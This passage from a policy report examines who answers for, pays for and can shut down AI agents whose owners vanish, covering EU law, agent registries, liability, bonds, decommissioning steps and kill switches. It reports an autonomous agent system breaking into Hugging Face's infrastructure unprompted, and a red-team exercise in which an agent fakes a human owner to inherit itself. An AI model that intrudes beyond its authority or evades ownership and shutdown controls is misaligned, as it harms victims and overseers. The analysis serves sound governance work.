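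| Who must stop it? | Nobody specifically, for an ordinary agent | Each operator of a system built on it, if an authority orders this | The deployer, if the system is high-risk and dangerous or breaks another law |
| Who must repair it? | Nobody | Companies that sell products containing it | The vendor, during any support period |
| Who pays an injured person? | The model company, if its model was defective | Companies that sell products containing it | The deployer, if national law makes it liable; the vendor, if the agent was defective |

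The first column describes the furniture maker after the start-up behind its purchasing agent closes. Buying timber is not a high-risk use, so Articles 18, 20 and 26 of the AI Act don't apply. If the firm used the agent through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't either. Nobody has a specific duty under these laws to pause the schedule, return the purchasing notes or delete the suppliers' passwords. The firm has to rely on its contract and bankruptcy law. Data protection law still applies, but it covers only people's details, so it doesn't protect a company's timber prices.

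If the agent ranked job applicants, the furniture maker would have more duties but not much more help. Article 26 would require the firm to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how it worked and suspend it if it seemed dangerous. If a serious incident occurred and the firm couldn't reach the start-up, the firm would have to report it under the rules that normally apply to providers. It would also have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, but only the logs it controlled. If the start-up hosted the agent, the logs might be on the start-up's servers and disappear when those shut down.

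In the second case, the Commission has nobody to send an Article 93 request to. The Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts free, open-source software that its maker doesn't earn money from, and a site that only hosts such software does not become its distributor. The Act also defines software as "computer code", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. A hobbyist who runs the model at home therefore has to handle any problems themselves.

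A company that sells a product containing the model must choose components carefully and fix their security flaws, including flaws in open-source ones. Normally it would also report a flaw to whoever maintains the component. Once the model's maker is gone, the company has to fix flaws without the maker's help, and it may be unable to remove a hidden fault in the weights without retraining or replacing the model.

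This arrangement could discourage businesses from rescuing abandoned products. A business that substantially modifies such a product and supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Volunteers who publish free repairs, as Moxie's former engineers did, would mostly avoid those duties, so the law makes unpaid rescue easier than a paid service that might last longer.

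In the third case, every company still exists. The furniture maker's invoice agent keeps asking customers to pay bills they have already settled. Chasing invoices isn't high-risk, so the AI Act does not require anyone to supervise the agent. Data protection law requires the firm to keep personal details accurate, which could cover a private customer's payment record. A customer who pays twice can normally reclaim the money under ordinary national law. The firm remains responsible even if the employee who built the agent has left.

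If the furniture maker's forgotten agent were high-risk, forgetting it would break Article 26 of the AI Act, because the firm would no longer have anyone overseeing it. But an inspector would probably hear about it only after someone complained, because the Act requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database but doesn't require this of most private deployers.

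## Who should answer and pay for an agent whose owner cannot be found?

The legal duties in the previous section are useful only if a victim or an authority knows who owes them. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

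OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Forlini (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, that the company found evidence on July 20 that the agents were its own, and that it said so publicly on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

Five days is fairly quick, but the circumstances were favourable. The operator was still in business, kept records of what its agents did and was willing to come forward. Even so, OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. If the operator had been a dissolved start-up or a hobbyist who had died, nobody would have read the alert.

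Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make AI companies disclose attacks by their agents (The Next Web, *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*). That would stop a company from keeping quiet, but it would not have sped up disclosure much in this case, because OpenAI went public the day after it found the evidence. Hugging Face at least knows whom to ask for compensation, but the law is unclear on who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without anyone telling it to (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*).

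### Number plates for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an ID that combines a unique identifier with facts about that copy. A system's name isn't enough, because anyone can send the same name, and a user account doesn't distinguish between one user's agents.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop held that August. The principal registers the agent with an independent registry and receives an identifier that works like a car's number plate. The identifier reveals nothing by itself, but anyone the agent harms can ask the registry to trace it to the principal. The registry can also hold a profile of the agent, including the model it uses, who authorised it and what it may do. Someone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier and profile for a small purchase, or demand the profile before accepting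 a large payment.

The technical standards are at an early stage. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a network of registries that would give each agent a permanent identifier. The proposal is an experimental internet draft from October 2026 that expires in April 2027.

An ID scheme would probably not have shortened Hugging Face's five days, because an intruder has no reason to show its ID. IDs would help more with agents that do ordinary business, which have a reason to show them when they want something from the other party, such as a bank account. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks for risky activities such as renting AI chips, so an agent without an ID might struggle to buy what it needs. They also warn that an agent shut out of the ordinary financial system could turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identities.

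Registries also go out of date. Hadfield and colleagues want their scheme to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and over 20 years many principals will die or go out of business. A registry could require principals to renew their entries every year. A missed renewal would warn hosts and payment companies that an agent might no longer have a principal, ideally before it harmed anyone.

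Suppose a self-funding agent sells bookkeeping to small firms, and its mistakes cost them $40,000 in tax penalties. The agent has $900 in its wallet. Whoever launched it left no name, and it has no registry entry. Who should answer for the agent, and who should pay the firms?

### Finders keepers

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) thinks old rules of property law can provide owners for orphaned agents. If someone can trace the agent, he would apply accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to. For example, a newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow.

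Fagan imagines a company, Parent, whose agent has instructions to make a profit. Without telling anyone, the agent sets up a business that sells medical software based on Parent's unsold ideas. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without human instruction. Fagan disagrees. He would give the whole business to Parent, because companies will invest less in useful agents if they cannot keep what the agents produce. Parent would also be responsible for any harm the business causes.

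Accession can work even when nobody knows who made an agent. If an employee leaves and an unexplained agent later turns up on a server that only the employer can use, the employer should own it. This rule makes sense for most forgotten agents at companies, since the employer can usually stop them and pay for their mistakes.

For an untraceable agent on a public cloud, Fagan prefers the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. The first person to gain decrypted access to the agent would own it. He would not automatically give the agent to the cloud company, which did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to improve it.

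Taking a lost agent away from its maker need not discourage people from making agents. In Fagan's example, a company spends $91 to build an agent worth $100. If the company never expected to lose the agent, an accidental loss could not have affected its decision to build. A company that expected a 10% chance of loss would have valued the agent at only $90 and would not have built it.

Capturing an agent may cost more than the agent is worth. In that case, governments or charities could offer a bounty to whoever takes custody of it or, if it is malicious, eliminates it. Fagan opposes automatic state ownership because the state would not control the agent until someone secured it, and nobody outside the state would have a reason to secure an agent the state already owned. Government agencies could still try to capture the agent themselves, and if they succeeded first, nobody would have to pay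 the bounty.

First possession does little to help the bookkeeping agent's customers. If the finder must pay the $40,000, nobody will want to claim the agent. If the finder doesn't take on old claims, the customers get nothing. Fagan's main concern is that ownerless agents could avoid taxes and undercut taxpaying businesses. The rule addresses that concern better because it gives the agent an owner from then on.

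The race to capture agents could also cause harm. Fagan acknowledges that cloud contracts and anti-hacking laws would have to change to allow capture, and people might then break into agents that only looked abandoned. Property law has a better model. A restaurant owner has to hold a customer's mislaid wallet for a time in case the customer returns. Someone who finds an agent could likewise have to publish a notice and wait before becoming its owner.

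Some agents keep their keys in sealed hardware, so a finder may be unable to gain decrypted access. Bounties also make fraud possible, since someone could release an untraceable agent and then collect the reward for catching it.

### Feral agents and their heirs

Hu and Fangting compare agents that have lost their principals to feral animals. Free-ranging cats kill more than a billion birds a year in the United States simply because they hunt well. An orphaned agent similarly keeps its abilities, but nobody corrects it when its behaviour drifts.

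Lawmakers could borrow from wildlife law by punishing people who abandon agents, letting finders keep the agents, or treating them as pests. Since no one can switch off a blockchain, treating agents as pests would mean cutting them off from services, for instance by having a stablecoin's issuer freeze their money. Some people might want to protect certain agents, as American law protects wild mustangs.

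Hu and Fangting's fictional standard is meant to keep agents from becoming feral. Every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

The designers then attacked their own rules, using language models to help them play both attacker and defender. Because the agent changes hands automatically when the registry records a death, a thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. The heir to a valuable agent would also have a motive to murder its owner.

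The defenders respond by requiring more witnesses, a waiting period in which a supposedly dead owner can object, and stricter proof that heirs are human. But these checks make a verified human identity more valuable, and so more worth faking. In the final round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents a human owner and heir, and inherits itself. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never settles, because each safeguard makes a new attack possible.

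Many of these failures come from making the transfer automatic. A probate court is slower, but it can question witnesses and reverse a fraudulent transfer. For an agent on an ordinary cloud account, a will that names someone to take over or close the account would avoid most of these problems.

An inheritance rule is also easy to evade because an agent's maker can ignore the standard, as Hu and Fangting admit. They leave open whether an heir may refuse an agent. Anyone due to inherit the bookkeeping agent along with its debts would be wise to refuse it. If the customers could identify the dead owner, they would do better to claim against the estate.

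### Suing the agent itself

The customers might sue the agent instead of its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating some agents as maritime law treats ships. Because a ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody pays the claim, the court can order the ship's sale and give the proceeds to the victims. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

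Treating the agent itself as a defendant would not require deciding whether it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. An agent could be a defendant without having a vote or a right to welfare.

They found that requiring a human sponsor for every agent, though simpler, would not be enough. The sponsor may die or hide behind anonymous companies. Even if victims find the sponsor, he may argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

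The comparison with ships has an important weakness, because a ship is usually worth a lot of money and cannot copy itself. The bookkeeping agent's customers would win a $40,000 judgment against a defendant with $900. Meanwhile, a copy of the agent could continue the business under a new name. Leibo and colleagues recognise this danger and compare it to closing an indebted company and opening a new one.

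Leibo and colleagues propose that agents should need a registration to do business. If a court revoked an agent's registration, other agents and the best model providers would refuse to deal with it. They also propose a "digital peculium", which is registered capital or insurance that an agent would need to cover the damage it might do. The name comes from the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings. If the law had required $50,000 in capital or insurance for bookkeeping agents, the customers could have recovered everything.

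The deposit is the most important part of this example, and lawmakers could require it from whoever registers the agent without making the agent a legal person. Hadfield and colleagues similarly doubt that accountability requires personhood, and warn that companies could use it to shift liability onto their agents. Fagan adds that an agent with legal personality could hide its earnings in untraceable agents of its own.

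President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a kind of company that people would own but only agents would run. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering the bill in August 2026, and a similar proposal had appeared in Delaware the month before. Because these companies would have human owners, the proposals don't address agents without owners.

Existing company law may make it easier to create agents without an owner. Fagan describes how someone could form an American limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw as its only member. A model state law lets a company without members continue for 90 days, but it is uncertain whether the company must dissolve after that.

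### Making the developer pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would extend the rule to developers of the most powerful AI models. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own".

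Making model developers liable would spare victims from having to find an agent's owner. If an ownerless agent caused a catastrophe using a powerful open-weight model, victims could claim compensation from the model's developer. The developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, including harm from modified versions, for five years after it released the weights. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims should not have to prove negligence, because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

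But the bill would cover very few agents. The model's training must have used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bookkeeping agent falls far below these limits. The bill also exempts deployers, so it would add no liability for the person who launched the agent, though victims could still use existing law.

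Five years of liability may be too short for models with open weights. If a developer published a model in January 2028, its liability under the bill would end in January 2033, but an agent could still be running on a copy. A longer period would protect more victims but make companies more reluctant to publish weights. And if the developer had gone bankrupt and had no money left, victims could not collect from it even under strict liability.

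A lawmaker could instead impose strict liability on whoever launches an agent. This would give people a good reason to keep track of their agents, but also a reason to launch them anonymously. The rule would work best if hosts refused to run agents without a registered principal.

### What orphaned oil wells show about bonds

All these rules leave open who pays when the responsible party has disappeared or has no money. Governments sometimes deal with this by requiring a bond before a company starts work. The company deposits money or provides a guarantee, which the government uses if the company fails to clean up.

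The American oil industry shows what happens when the bonds are too small. A company that has finished with a well is supposed to plug it and restore the site. The Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program FY 2025 Annual Report* (2025) generally defines an orphaned well as one that is not in authorised use and whose operator cannot be found or cannot plug it and restore the site.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than ten years earlier. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that monitors federal spending, puts the average cost of cleaning up a well at $71,000. The average bond therefore covered about 3% of the average cleanup cost.

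Between July 2017 and April 2019, the government identified 89 new orphaned wells that it would have to clean up because their bonds were too small. Based on average costs and bond values, the cleanup would cost about $6.3 million, of which the bonds would cover $190,000. The campaign group WORC, summarising GAO's findings, reports that 82% of the bonds were still at minimum amounts set in the 1950s and 1960s. At least 99.5% of federal wells had bonds too small to cover even a low-cost cleanup of about $20,000.

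In 2024, the government raised the minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for each lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers* (2026) reports that the government has since proposed returning to the old amounts. Under the proposal, a company with 50 wells in one state could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, or $500 per well.

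Taxpayers have covered much of the shortfall. A 2021 law provided about $4.7 billion in grants for plugging orphaned wells and restoring their sites, according to the National Academies. The energy research institute IEEFA notes that Texas added a one-time $100 million in 2025. Yet the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. A Texas campaigner quoted by Oil & Gas Watch says companies sell old wells to ever smaller firms, some of which go out of business. Texas also lets companies postpone plugging indefinitely.

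A bond for AI agents could fail in the same ways. If lawmakers never raised the required amount, the bond would lose its value over time. If one bond covered all of a company's agents, a company with thousands would pay almost nothing for each. And if the bond did not have to be renewed when an agent changed owners, companies could sell their riskiest agents to a firm with no money.

A clean-up fund should also choose its targets carefully. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) examines clean-ups in six states that cost about $145 million in total. It estimates their benefits at only $30 million to $40 million, though from limited data. Dealing first with the wells that do the most environmental damage would usually be worth the cost. A fund for agents should likewise deal with active ones before dormant ones.

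The comparison with wells works better for the cost of stopping an agent than for the harm it may do. A well stays in one place, and engineers can estimate the cost of plugging it. An agent may cost very little to stop once someone finds it, but the losses it causes could range from a duplicate order to a national emergency. A bond could cover tracing and stopping the agent, while insurance or a shared fund would be better for compensating victims.

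### Who would pay into a fund for AI?

No government or researcher appears to have published a detailed plan to make AI companies post clean-up bonds or file wind-down plans. Leibo and colleagues' proposal for registered capital or insurance comes closest to a bond for individual agents, but they do not say how large it should be.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the nearest thing to a clean-up fund. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading companies would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. American states already have similar arrangements for insurance companies that fail.

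Suppose a company caused $60 billion in damage and could pay only $20 billion. Its competitors would owe the other $40 billion, and one with a quarter of their combined risk score would pay $10 billion. Friedman argues that this would give companies a reason to watch each other and share safety methods. The arrangement might also make a company less careful, since others would pay part of its bill. He therefore suggests that the company responsible should normally have to exhaust its own money first.

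Friedman's plan would not help with ordinary ownerless agents. It covers only catastrophes, and only after a court finds a leading AI company liable. As Friedman acknowledges, sharing the unpaid part of a bill has little effect if companies are rarely liable. The plan also would not cover a small start-up that closed and left its agents running.

A small levy might work better for everyday losses. Suppose there were 100,000 registered agents, 2% of them became ownerless each year, and tracing and stopping each one cost $500. A fund would need $1 million a year, or $10 per registered agent. If 20 of those 2,000 ownerless agents each caused $40,000 in losses, compensation would add $8 per registered agent. These figures are invented, but the cost could be modest as long as serious harm remained rare.

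The levy's main weakness is that no one would pay it for unregistered agents, which might cause much of the harm. Hosting companies could collect it as part of their computing charges, which even an anonymous agent usually has to pay. Careful owners would then pay for harm left by careless ones, which is somewhat unfair, but leaving the loss with the bookkeeping agent's customers would be worse. Without the fund, those customers could at most recover a share of the $900, if a court could reach the wallet.

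## What does a sound decommissioning procedure contain?

If an owner shuts an agent down properly, a clean-up fund has nothing to pay for. Several standards describe how to retire a computer system, but most barely mention agents, and the standards are usually voluntary for private companies.

### What the standards ask for

The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its Govern 1.7 provision, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without adding to their risks (NIST). Another provision covers keeping an inventory of AI systems. NIST's *Govern*, part of a playbook of suggested actions, recommends that the inventory include contact details for the people involved with each system. The playbook is voluntary, and NIST says it isn't a checklist.

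In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. One entry, which myctrl.tools reproduces as *GV-1.7-002*, lists factors to consider when decommissioning a system, including data leaks after the shutdown, other systems that depend on it, and users' "emotional entanglement" with it. Some GPT-4o users formed this kind of attachment. The entry doesn't explain what a company should do about any of these factors.

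Australia's rules are more concrete. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers decommissioning in three statements. Under Statement 40, an agency plans the shutdown, works out what depends on the system and tells everyone affected. Under Statement 41, it keeps compliance records, disables the system and wipes or reuses the equipment. Under Statement 42, it writes a final report. Under a June 2026 addendum, agencies also shut down each AI agent's processes, decommission its memory, and remove or reuse its tools and logs.

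The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Decommissioning assets* gives the best practical advice, although it doesn't mention AI. It recommends thinking about a system's retirement before buying it, testing a plan for restoring it, and watching for problems after it is gone.

Several standards from the International Organization for Standardization and its partner, the IEC, also cover the end of an AI system's life. ISO/IEC 22989 treats retirement as the last stage of the system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 5338 includes a disposal process. Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they manage AI in general. All three standards date from 2022 or 2023, before agents were in wide use.

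| Document | Who has to follow it | Detail on ending an agent |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Nobody | None, beyond dependencies between AI systems |
| Australian technical standard | Australian agencies that adopt it | None in the original text |
| Australian addendum on agents | Australian agencies, as best-practice guidance | Processes, memory, tools and logs |
| ISO/IEC standards | Companies that promise to in a contract or seek certification | None specific to agents |
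| NCSC guidance | Nobody | None |

All three statements in the Australian standard use "must", but they bind only agencies that have adopted the standard. Under the government's impact assessment tool, agencies "should" apply it (Digital Transformation Agency). A separate government policy does require agencies to name an accountable owner for each use of AI and keep an internal register, according to ACS (2025), Australia's professional association for technology workers.

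*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the most detailed official guidance on agents, covers their design, development, deployment and operation but has no section on retiring them. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It recommends keeping a register of agents and issuing credentials that expire when a job is done, both of which would make a later shutdown much easier.

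### The AI Debris protocol

These standards mostly deal with equipment, data and access. Frimpong focuses more on what remains in an organisation after its AI system has gone. Staff may still use categories the system created, its scores may still be in the records, and people may have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Frimpong calls this "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds: lost trust, unassigned responsibility, lost skills, contaminated records, leftover routines and harm that nobody has put right.

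An auditor can try to assess each kind from evidence. For lost skills, the auditor would check whether staff could do the task competently today without the system, and for contaminated records, whether current files still contain the system's classifications.

The AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol has 13 steps, numbered from 0 to 12.

| Steps | What the organisation does | Examples of required evidence |
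|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Authorises the withdrawal, preserves past outputs and records what the system was used for | Signed authorisation, decision logs, list of user roles |
| 3–4 | Reviews incidents and checks other records for contamination | Incident register, history of each data set |
| 5–7 | Looks for leftover routines, lost skills, lost trust and exclusion | Procedures before and after, staff interviews, complaints |
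| 8–9 | Lets people challenge past decisions and names someone responsible for the remaining risk | Appeals channel, named officer |
| 10–12 | Fixes problems, informs the public and records the lessons | List of corrections, public notice, final review |

Frimpong's evidence is much stronger for lasting harm than for lasting habits. In the Dutch benefits case, families were still waiting for compensation after the algorithm was gone, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The example for habits is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". No public account shows whether recruiters kept any of its biases after Amazon dropped it, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence is an inference.

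The protocol is untested. Frimpong describes no organisation that has used it, so nobody knows how long it takes or whether it finds problems that an ordinary review would miss.

The protocol also has gaps when applied to agents. No step covers cancelling credentials, pausing schedules or looking for sub-agents. The organisation names a responsible officer only at step 9, which is too late for an agent that can still spend money. The protocol would work best for systems that make important decisions about people, when used alongside a technical shutdown procedure.

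Frimpong also acknowledges that a company following the protocol produces written evidence of its own failures, which others could use against it in court. Frimpong therefore doubts that voluntary use will spread, and wants regulators or large customers to require the protocol. Companies that report honestly would get some legal protection, as people who report aviation incidents do.

### Retiring the purchasing agent

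Suppose the furniture maker decides to replace its purchasing agent with another vendor's product. The start-up that built the old agent is still in business, and nothing has gone wrong.

The firm first puts one person in charge, say the workshop manager. In its addendum, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly asks agencies to make a human accountable for each agent's behaviour (*Whole of AI lifecycle*). The manager needs authority over the payment card and the supplier accounts to finish the job, and a deputy in case she leaves before it is done.

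She then lists what the agent uses and what uses it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends studying the agent's last 60 days of activity. The logs show four suppliers, the stock list, the card and two sub-agents that compare prices. But the agent buys varnish only once a quarter, so 60 days of logs could omit the varnish order, and checking a year of orders would be safer.

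The other half of the list is harder, because people and programs may rely on the agent in ways its logs don't show. The workshop's delivery calendar, for instance, takes its dates from the agent's notes. NCSC gives the example of a temperature control system that seems to affect only the temperature, but turning it off makes all the equipment in the room overheat.

While the subscription still works, the manager exports the notes, instructions and logs. She also tests the replacement for two weeks, letting it suggest orders but not place them, so that the firm doesn't buy everything twice. The NCSC advises making sure a replacement works before doing anything irreversible.

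On Friday evening she pauses the agent's schedule and turns off its other triggers, such as incoming emails. She doesn't delete the agent yet, because she may need to restart it if the replacement fails on Monday.

Three purchases are still open. The firm has paid for $1,400 of timber due on Tuesday, so she leaves that order alone. A $260 glue order is awaiting confirmation, and she cancels it because the replacement has already suggested a cheaper one. The agent also set up a monthly order for screws on a supplier's website. That order would have continued without the agent because the supplier's system repeats it.

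She cancels the agent's credentials only after that, because cancelling them first might have interrupted an order and left timber reserved but not bought. She cancels each password or key at the service that issued it, and removes the card from the supplier accounts.

Cancelling a retired agent's key can break other programs that use it. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew's article that each agent have its own key. If the delivery calendar reads the stock list with the agent's key, the manager has to give the calendar a new key before cancelling the old one. She then tries the old key to make sure that it no longer opens the stock list. NHIMG, a site about credentials for software, also recommends checking that none of the agent's other credentials still work and that no other program is repeating its tasks.

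She asks the start-up to stop the two price-checking sub-agents and confirm this in writing. Cancelling the credentials first also removes access for any sub-agent she doesn't know about. If such a sub-agent keeps trying to log in, the refused attempts may reveal where it is running.

This sequence suits a planned retirement. In an emergency, she should cancel the credentials and block the card immediately. An agent that placed a $2,000 order every five minutes would spend $24,000 in an hour, far more than it would cost to sort out a few half-finished orders.

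### Deleting data without destroying evidence

The start-up still has two years of purchasing notes and activity logs. If it keeps everything, a thief or a competitor might get its prices, but if it deletes everything, it may be unable to show what the agent ordered when a supplier sends an unexpected bill.

Statement 41 of Australia's standard requires an agency to preserve any records related to the system, but also to end its cloud services "ensuring no data remains". An agency can do both by moving the records to a separate archive before wiping the system. This is easier to get wrong with agents, because the addendum directs agencies to remove or reuse each agent's logs, which may be the best record of what the agent did.

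The experts in IT Brew's article disagree too. Bourgault would archive the agent's prompts, guardrails and reference material so that the company could restore it quickly. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight describes a cleanup that leaves things almost "as if the agent never existed". Pocknell's approach makes sense for access and Bourgault's for records, so the furniture maker can destroy everything that would let the agent act while keeping an account of what it did.

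| Item | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Cancel and destroy them at once | They are useful only for gaining access |
| Orders, approvals and payments | Keep them as long as tax and contract law require | A supplier or tax inspector may ask about them |
| Activity logs | Keep a read-only copy for a fixed period, without passwords | They show how a mistake happened |
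| Instructions and settings | Keep a copy without keys | They explain the agent's choices and allow a restart |
| Memory | Keep it until the replacement has worked for a full purchasing cycle, then delete what nobody needs | It may hold useful facts, but also private ones |

The agent's memory needs the most careful reading. It may contain useful notes that are also personal data, such as a note that a supplier's sales representative gives bigger discounts just before her holidays. European data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, although they can keep what they need for a legal claim. If a dispute begins, the manager should suspend deletion of anything relevant.

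Neither the agent nor the person who built it should be able to erase the logs on their own, since either may have made the mistake that the logs would reveal. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they cannot alter logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it.

The manager can't inspect the start-up's servers, so she has to trust that it has deleted its copies. The NCSC recommends getting evidence, typically a certificate, when an outside company destroys data. A certificate doesn't prove that every backup is gone, but the firm can point to it if its prices turn up elsewhere.

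### Watching for leftovers and closing the file

The manager should keep watching for longer than the agent's longest cycle. This agent bought varnish every quarter, so 100 days would be sensible. She looks for refused logins, unexpected card charges and unexplained order confirmations.

She should also look for the kind of debris Frimpong describes. Suppose the agent labelled a timber merchant "unreliable" two years ago after one late delivery, and copied the label into the stock list. The replacement reads the same list, so it avoids the merchant too, and the firm pays more for oak without knowing why. A login monitor wouldn't detect this, so someone has to review the agent's labels and rules and decide which to keep.

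The closing record can fit on one page. It should give the date and reason for the shutdown, list each cancelled credential, and state what happened to the open orders, where the archive is, and when to delete it. It should also name whoever will answer questions later. New Zealand's government security manual ends the process with a sign-off and a review to check that nothing was missed (GCSB, 2025).

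If the firm has a register of agents, the manager should mark this one as retired but leave the entry in place. An employee who finds an old key three years later can work out what it was for.

For a firm with a dozen employees, all this might take a day or two of work, spread over several months. An agent that only read the stock list and drafted orders for a person to send would need much less.

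### Copies that the maker can't reach

This procedure works because the furniture maker and the start-up control everything they need to shut down. The maker of an open-weight model can stop its own service, take down its download page and warn users about known faults, but it can't decommission the copies that other people run. It doesn't know where most of them are and has no access to the credentials of the agents built on them.

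NIST's generative AI profile lists the use of open-source models as a factor in decommissioning, but offers no solution. Each operator has to retire its own system. The model's developer can help by publishing a clear end-of-support date and an address for fault reports. It should also keep its account name on sites such as Hugging Face, so that nobody else can take it.

### Do organisations follow these procedures?

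Nobody appears to have checked how often organisations complete a procedure like this one. The available surveys cover only whether organisations have one, and about a fifth of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said they did. Roval AI's *Agent decommissioning* cites a 2025 report by Okta, which sells identity software, as finding that only 10% of companies had well-developed strategies for managing machine identities throughout their lives. Machine identities include those of ordinary programs as well as agents.

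Use of agents seems to be well ahead of plans for retiring them. IT Brew reports that 53% of the large American companies in a 2026 survey by the consultancy KPMG had adopted agents. The three surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing their figures gives only a rough idea of the gap.

A company may also have a formal process that it doesn't follow. tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (2026) explains why companies put off retiring AI features they built themselves. Customers have to act by a fixed date when a vendor retires a model, but a company can postpone retiring its own feature indefinitely, and nobody earns a promotion for retiring one. According to the post, turning off the feature is easy, but dealing with its prompts, tests and records of past incidents can take three months. This is one blogger's account, but the incentives it describes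 are common.

The furniture maker could set an end date when it first installs an agent. If the agent's credentials expired every six months, someone would have to decide twice a year whether the firm still needed it. But a useful agent would stop ordering glue if the manager missed the reminder.

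## Who should hold the power to shut an agent down?

The workshop manager could retire the purchasing agent because she controlled the supplier accounts and the payment card, and because the start-up did what she asked. If she had died or the start-up had closed, someone else would have needed the power to stop the agent. Giving more people that power makes it more likely that one of them will be around to use it, but also that one of them will misuse it.

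### Model, process and authority

A kill switch is any way for an authorised party to stop a model or an agent. It can act on the model, the agent's process or the agent's authority.

Stopping the model leaves every agent that depends on it, including the useful ones, unable to make decisions. Stopping the process ends one agent's current run, but its credentials still work and a schedule may restart it. Revoking the agent's authority means cancelling its credentials and its permission to act for its principal. The program may keep running, but it can no longer make purchases for the principal, such as buying timber.

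Different parties can hold these powers. Ferreira argues that the principal is responsible for an agent while its mandate is in force, and that the current owner is responsible when the agent has no mandate. By that rule, if the furniture maker cancels its contract and the start-up leaves the agent running, the start-up is responsible for what the agent does next. Ferreira therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

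Salesforce's MuleSoft has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It can presumably block only credentials that MuleSoft's own systems manage, so a key that an employee pasted into a settings file elsewhere would still work.

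### What each holder can stop

| Holder | What it can stop | What happens if the holder disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A model on its own servers, for one account or for everyone | The hosted model stops once nobody pays for the servers; downloaded copies keep running |
| Deployer | The agent's credentials and tasks, and usually its schedule | The agent is orphaned, and its credentials work until they expire or the issuer cancels them |
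| Host | Processes and schedules on its own machines | The process stops, but its keys stay valid and copies may run elsewhere |
| Payment provider | New spending through its service | The agent loses that source of money but can use anything it has prepaid |
| Independent custodian | Whatever its contract and the software allow | Nobody can use its key, unless it named a successor |
| Government | Whatever it can order companies to stop | Another office may inherit the power, but an order still needs a company to obey it |

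The deployer should normally have the main authority to shut an agent down, since it knows what the agent is for and what will break without it. But the deployer may stop paying attention, so someone else needs to be able to shut the agent down too. The host is usually the best choice, because it can pause one agent without deleting anything.

The model developer has less precise control. The start-up sends all its customers' requests through one account, so if the developer suspended that account, every customer's agent would stop. A payment provider could block the timber orders but couldn't stop the invoice agent, which does its damage by email.

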